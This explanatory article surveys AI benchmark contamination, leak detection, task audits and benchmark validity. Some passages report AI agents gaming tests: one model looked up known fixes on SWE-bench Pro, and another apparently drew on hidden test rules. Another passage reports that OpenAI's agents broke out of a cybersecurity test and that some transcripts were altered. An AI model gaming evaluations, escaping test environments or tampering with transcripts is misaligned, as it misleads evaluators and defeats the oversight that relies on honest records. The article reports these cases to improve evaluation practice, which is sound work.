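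A large drop does not prove memorisation either, because the new questions may be harder in a way that nobody controlled for, as *Excess Separability* (2026) points out. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes another 2024 twin, for a question-answering benchmark, that had to pass four statistical similarity checks. Some models still scored up to 16 points higher on the public version, and the checks cannot rule out differences they did not measure.

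The size of a score drop can also depend on who runs the test. GSM-Symbolic, a well-known study, changed the names and numbers in GSM8K problems and reported that the score of Google's gemma-7b fell from 50.0% to 25.6%. When *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) repeated the test, the same model's score fell from 48.0% to 47.7%. But phi-2's drop was larger in the repeat, at 20 points instead of about 12.

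### Twins written by a program

Writing a twin of a benchmark problem by hand is expensive, especially if the problem is hard. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn each existing problem into a small program. "Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob" becomes a template with slots for two names and two numbers, n and k, and code that returns n − k. They used a program to generate new problems only if it reproduced the original answer. Converting all 1,319 GSM8K problems cost about $100.

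Researchers tested 16 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on new versions of four benchmarks. The benchmarks included AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and Beyond-AIME, whose problems are at least as hard as AIME's hardest.

| Benchmark | Difficulty for these models | How widely the problems had circulated | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Easy | Very widely | +0.35 points |
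| Beyond-AIME | Hard | Much less | Almost none |
| AIME 2025 | Hard | Widely, but for less time | About half the AIME 2024 drop |
| AIME 2024 | Hard | Widely | −14.2 points (84.5% to 70.3%) |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the AIME drop reflects familiarity with particular problems, because the same procedure left Beyond-AIME scores unchanged. That is a reasonable reading, and the smaller drop for AIME 2025 supports it. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a 14-point drop could come from about four of them going from always solved to never solved. All 16 models were tested on the same new versions, so a few unexpectedly hard ones would have lowered every model's score.

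In the published failures, a model relied on some feature of the original solution that no longer applied to the new numbers. The model may have remembered the original, or the new numbers may have made the problem harder by removing a shortcut that anyone would have used. Experts confirmed that the new answers were correct. To find out whether the new versions were harder, the researchers could time people on both sets, as was done for GSM1k.

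Evaluators can also use altered versions of coding tasks. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) reran MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. The drops are striking because, according to the research group Epoch AI, DeepSWE's creators wrote its tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the public projects. However, some of the altered tasks may simply be harder.

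### Benchmarks that keep changing

A published twin can leak like any other benchmark, so some evaluators keep replacing their questions. LiveBench adds new problems every month, according to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026). *OS-Omni* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate computers, releases its tasks in numbered waves of 300 and reports every score with its wave number. Each wave is meant to be harder than the last.

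Other evaluators publish part of a benchmark and keep the rest private, then compare the scores. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests how well models use software tools, has 500 public and 500 private tasks. Most models scored higher on the public half, with gaps from −0.8 to +9.6 points. The average gap was 8.4 points for OpenAI's models, 4.8 for Anthropic's and 3.8 for open-source models. *MCP-Atlas* treats these gaps as a reason to investigate, not as evidence of contamination.

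The public and private parts of a test can differ in difficulty by accident, so a score gap between them does not by itself show that answers leaked. On *AusClinBench* (2026), which covers Australian clinical policy, 28 models scored an average of 3.8 points lower on the 30 public questions than on the 112 private ones. Leaked answers would not produce a gap in that direction. An evaluator could allow for differences in difficulty by comparing the gap for models trained before the public questions appeared with the gap for later models. If the gap in favour of the public questions is larger for later models, different difficulty cannot explain the increase.

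Even a private set of new questions blocks only one kind of contamination. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five, according to what the model has learned or found:

- **The question itself**, in the original words or a paraphrase. Keeping the questions private prevents this.
- **The source behind the question.** A private medical test may draw on published case reports that the model has read.
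- **The outcome.** A model asked to "predict" an event may have trained on news about it.
- **The pattern.** The numbers are new, but the model has seen thousands of problems with the same structure.
- **The answer, during the test.** An agent may find it on the web or in the test's own files.

They also had coders check 41 documents that report or discuss AI evaluations. None of the documents dealt with all five kinds. The coders often disagreed about which questions applied to a document, so the audit's detailed percentages are less reliable than that overall result.

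### Looking for leaked answers

Benchmark creators can put a *canary string*, a unique run of random characters, in every file they publish. AI developers can then search their training data for the string and remove the files that contain it. If a model reproduces the string, it was almost certainly trained on one of those files. Failure to reproduce it doesn't rule out contamination, because the training data may include a copy of the questions without the string, such as one pasted into a forum post.

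Developers can also search their training data for long runs of words that match a benchmark. Outsiders usually cannot see the data, so they rely on indirect evidence. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, used public tools to check 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and flagged 13.8% as contaminated. The rate reached 66.7% in philosophy, but the sample averaged only nine questions per subject, so that figure may represent six of nine questions. Without the training data, outsiders cannot use a match to prove that a particular model learned from the question.

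Text searches also miss paraphrases. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which the usual filters failed to catch reworded test questions. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on those questions matched GPT-4's performance.

Memory tests check a model's own output for leaked benchmark questions. Qin and colleagues studied four *base models*, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained as assistants. They gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model wrote it out in full, with any answer options and the correct answer.

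Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, together with the official solutions. It even copied a typing error, "examble". Guesswork could not produce this. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong:

| Base model | Original average | Leaked questions counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
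| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

Adjusting for leaked questions moved ERNIE from first place to last and cut its GSM8K score from 91.2% to 17.2%. The adjusted scores probably understate its ability, because it could have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them. A new set of questions of the same kind and difficulty would give a better estimate.

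A negative result on a memory test is much weaker evidence than a positive one and, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge, does not establish that the training data was clean. The same test found only 6.1% of HumanEval+ in ERNIE, although HumanEval+ reuses HumanEval's problems with more tests. This is probably because its official solutions are different and the strict rule required an exact match. The rule would also miss a model that had learned a paraphrase, or one that knew the answers but did not recite them.

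Memory tests can also raise false alarms. All four models seemed to reproduce 13–14% of the WinoGrande benchmark, but its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model that sees one sentence can often write the other without having memorised it. Evaluators can estimate the rate of false alarms by running the same test on questions that no model has seen. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) did this with a test in which models guess a missing answer option. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro guessed correctly much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks, but still got some right, perhaps because the other options gave hints.

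### Reading the tasks and the transcripts

The audits of SWE-bench began with tasks that strong models failed. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents complete by typing commands. People and AI models reviewed the tasks before release, and testers looked for ways to cheat, but users still filed more than 50 reports of faults within months.

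The researchers divided the audit among several AI agents. One gathered each task's files, records of earlier attempts and users' complaints. Another identified the fault and proposed a repair. A third challenged that diagnosis and ran the official solution to see whether it still worked. The benchmark's maintainers made the final decisions and repaired 28 tasks.

In 16 of these tasks, the instructions and the tests disagreed. One test required an agent to leave a database file completely unchanged, although the instructions never mentioned this. Twelve tasks had broken because something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or website. Eight had problems with the test environment, such as too little memory. (Some tasks had more than one fault.)

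The AI system flagged 35 tasks. When checked against the maintainers' list, 20 of the flags (57.1%) were correct and 15 were false alarms. The system found 71.4% of the 28 faulty tasks and missed eight. Random flags would have been right about 31% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the system, because it had helped produce the list. The system is useful for deciding which tasks people should review first, but it cannot replace human reviewers.

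Repairing the benchmark changed agents' scores more than their ranking. Across 19 agents, the ranks before and after the repairs had a correlation of 0.958. An agent that scored 60% on the old version would typically score about 64.5% on the new one. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, gained over 7 points more than expected from this pattern and climbed three places.

Evaluators also need to inspect suspicious passes. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* requires a full record of every successful attempt and gives no credit if the agent found the solution online. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that an AI auditor at the coding company Cursor judged that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the known fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro.

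Transcripts sometimes contain information that the agent should not have. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and its hidden test checks the range of each voice. When Qin and colleagues asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges, although the task had not mentioned them. The model could also have learned the ranges from a music textbook, so comparing it with an earlier model is more informative. An AI judge found apparent knowledge of hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro but only 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. In an earlier study by Schaeffer and Räuker, the newer model kept following a hidden rule even after the researchers edited the task to contradict it.

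Transcript review fails if an agent can tamper with the transcripts. Angulo and colleagues note that this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and some of the transcripts were altered. They recommend monitoring the boundary around the test separately.

### Comparing scores with real work

A benchmark can have fair, unleaked tasks and still give the wrong idea of how useful a model is. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests with the judgement of people who maintain the software. An earlier METR comparison covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR staff did the reviewing. In the 2026 study, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each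 patch.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so an approval rate of 34% became an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic ones, and about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

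Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the problem. METR's standard error of 2.7 points understates the uncertainty in the size of the gap because it treats the 68% rate for human patches as exact. That rate is based on only 47 patches and has a standard error of about 7 points. If the true rate were 61%, the adjusted score would be about 56% instead of 50%, and if it were 75%, the score would be about 45%.

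METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can revise a patch after a review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for current models. METR found weak evidence that the maintainers' scores were rising more slowly than the benchmark's, but the trend depended on which models METR included.

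The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. It measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at first. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

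This rise is strong evidence that recent progress goes well beyond memorised answers and familiar exam questions. But the index is now a target too. Developers can train on similar projects, and an agent may learn to produce work that impresses a judge without meeting the client's needs.

### Whether the test fits the claim

Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that AI developers know much more about raising scores than about building meaningful benchmarks. A test has *construct validity* if its scores support claims about the ability it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences held between 2018 and 2024.

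Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most defined the ability they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". At least 27% chose some questions because they were easy to obtain, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

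A set of questions that is easy to obtain can miss part of the ability it is meant to measure. AIME contestants may not use calculators, so the problems use numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues point out that a high score may therefore not carry over to problems with larger numbers. The ratings in their review involved judgement, and two experts who reviewed the same paper agreed only moderately. Their review covers academic papers up to 2024, but not the private tests that AI companies now use.

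Agreement between benchmarks is weaker evidence of validity than it may seem. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a single factor, general capability, accounts for most of the variation in models' scores. A new "legal reasoning" test would therefore probably agree with existing legal tests even if it measured nothing specific to law. To justify the name, its creators would have to show that it predicts performance on legal work better than a general test does.

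A benchmark can also measure something other than the ability it is meant to test. In Buchanan and colleagues' experiments, more than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ran out of time. GPT-5.4's score differed by 20 points between two *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools, but the gap disappeared when the researchers extended the time limit. The original scores partly measured speed, which may matter to a user but is different from the ability to do the task.

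### When to keep, repair or retire a benchmark

The checks point to different actions:

| What the checks find | What to do |
|---|---|
| The leading models differ by more than chance and do about as well on new questions | Keep the benchmark |
| Some tasks are faulty, but the others still separate the models | Repair or remove those tasks and rerun the models |
| Scores fall sharply on new questions that people find no harder | Replace the questions |
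| The leading models make almost no genuine mistakes | Stop using it to rank them, but keep it to catch later declines |
| High scores do not predict good work | Change the tasks or the grading, since more questions of the same kind will not help |

Evaluators should set thresholds before they see the results. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k when three independent open models reached 95% or in June 2025, whichever came first. AusClinBench also set a rule in advance, that models would "clear the bar" if the best model's whole confidence interval was above 90%. It raised the threshold to 95% after the results were in, and lists this as a limitation. If the interval is calculated from all 142 questions, the change cut the number of mistakes a model could make and still pass from seven to two.

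*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* proposes giving a benchmark less weight as the gaps between its top scores shrink. This automatic rule works for saturation, but it can reward contamination. A leak that helps only some models widens the gaps, as it did for ERNIE, so the rule would give the benchmark more weight when it should give it less.

Evaluators can retire a benchmark before a perfect replacement exists. The testing company Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its rankings, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, although models' lower scores on MaxxBench suggest that DeepSWE may have problems too.

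### The cost of private and changing tests

Keeping questions private makes them harder to steal, but it also prevents outsiders from finding faulty tasks or checking the grading. An evaluator can publish a hash of the questions, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. This can later prove that the questions stayed the same, but not that they were fair. Publishing the questions later, as Zhang and colleagues promised to do with GSM1k, lets outsiders check them, though people may already have acted on the scores by then.

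Changing the questions also makes it hard to compare new scores with old ones. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up programs, does not compare scores between versions 1.0 and 1.1 because the instructions, grading and test platform all changed. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) corrects a two-year-old benchmark of office tasks and treats results as comparable only from the new version onwards. With OS-Omni, a lower score on a later wave could simply mean that the wave was harder.

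Evaluators can link two versions of a benchmark by running the same models on both, as Buchanan and colleagues did with 19 agents. The resulting formula converts an average score reasonably well, but it would have been wrong by more than 7 points for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. For an accurate comparison, evaluators have to rerun the older models, which is impossible once a company withdraws them.
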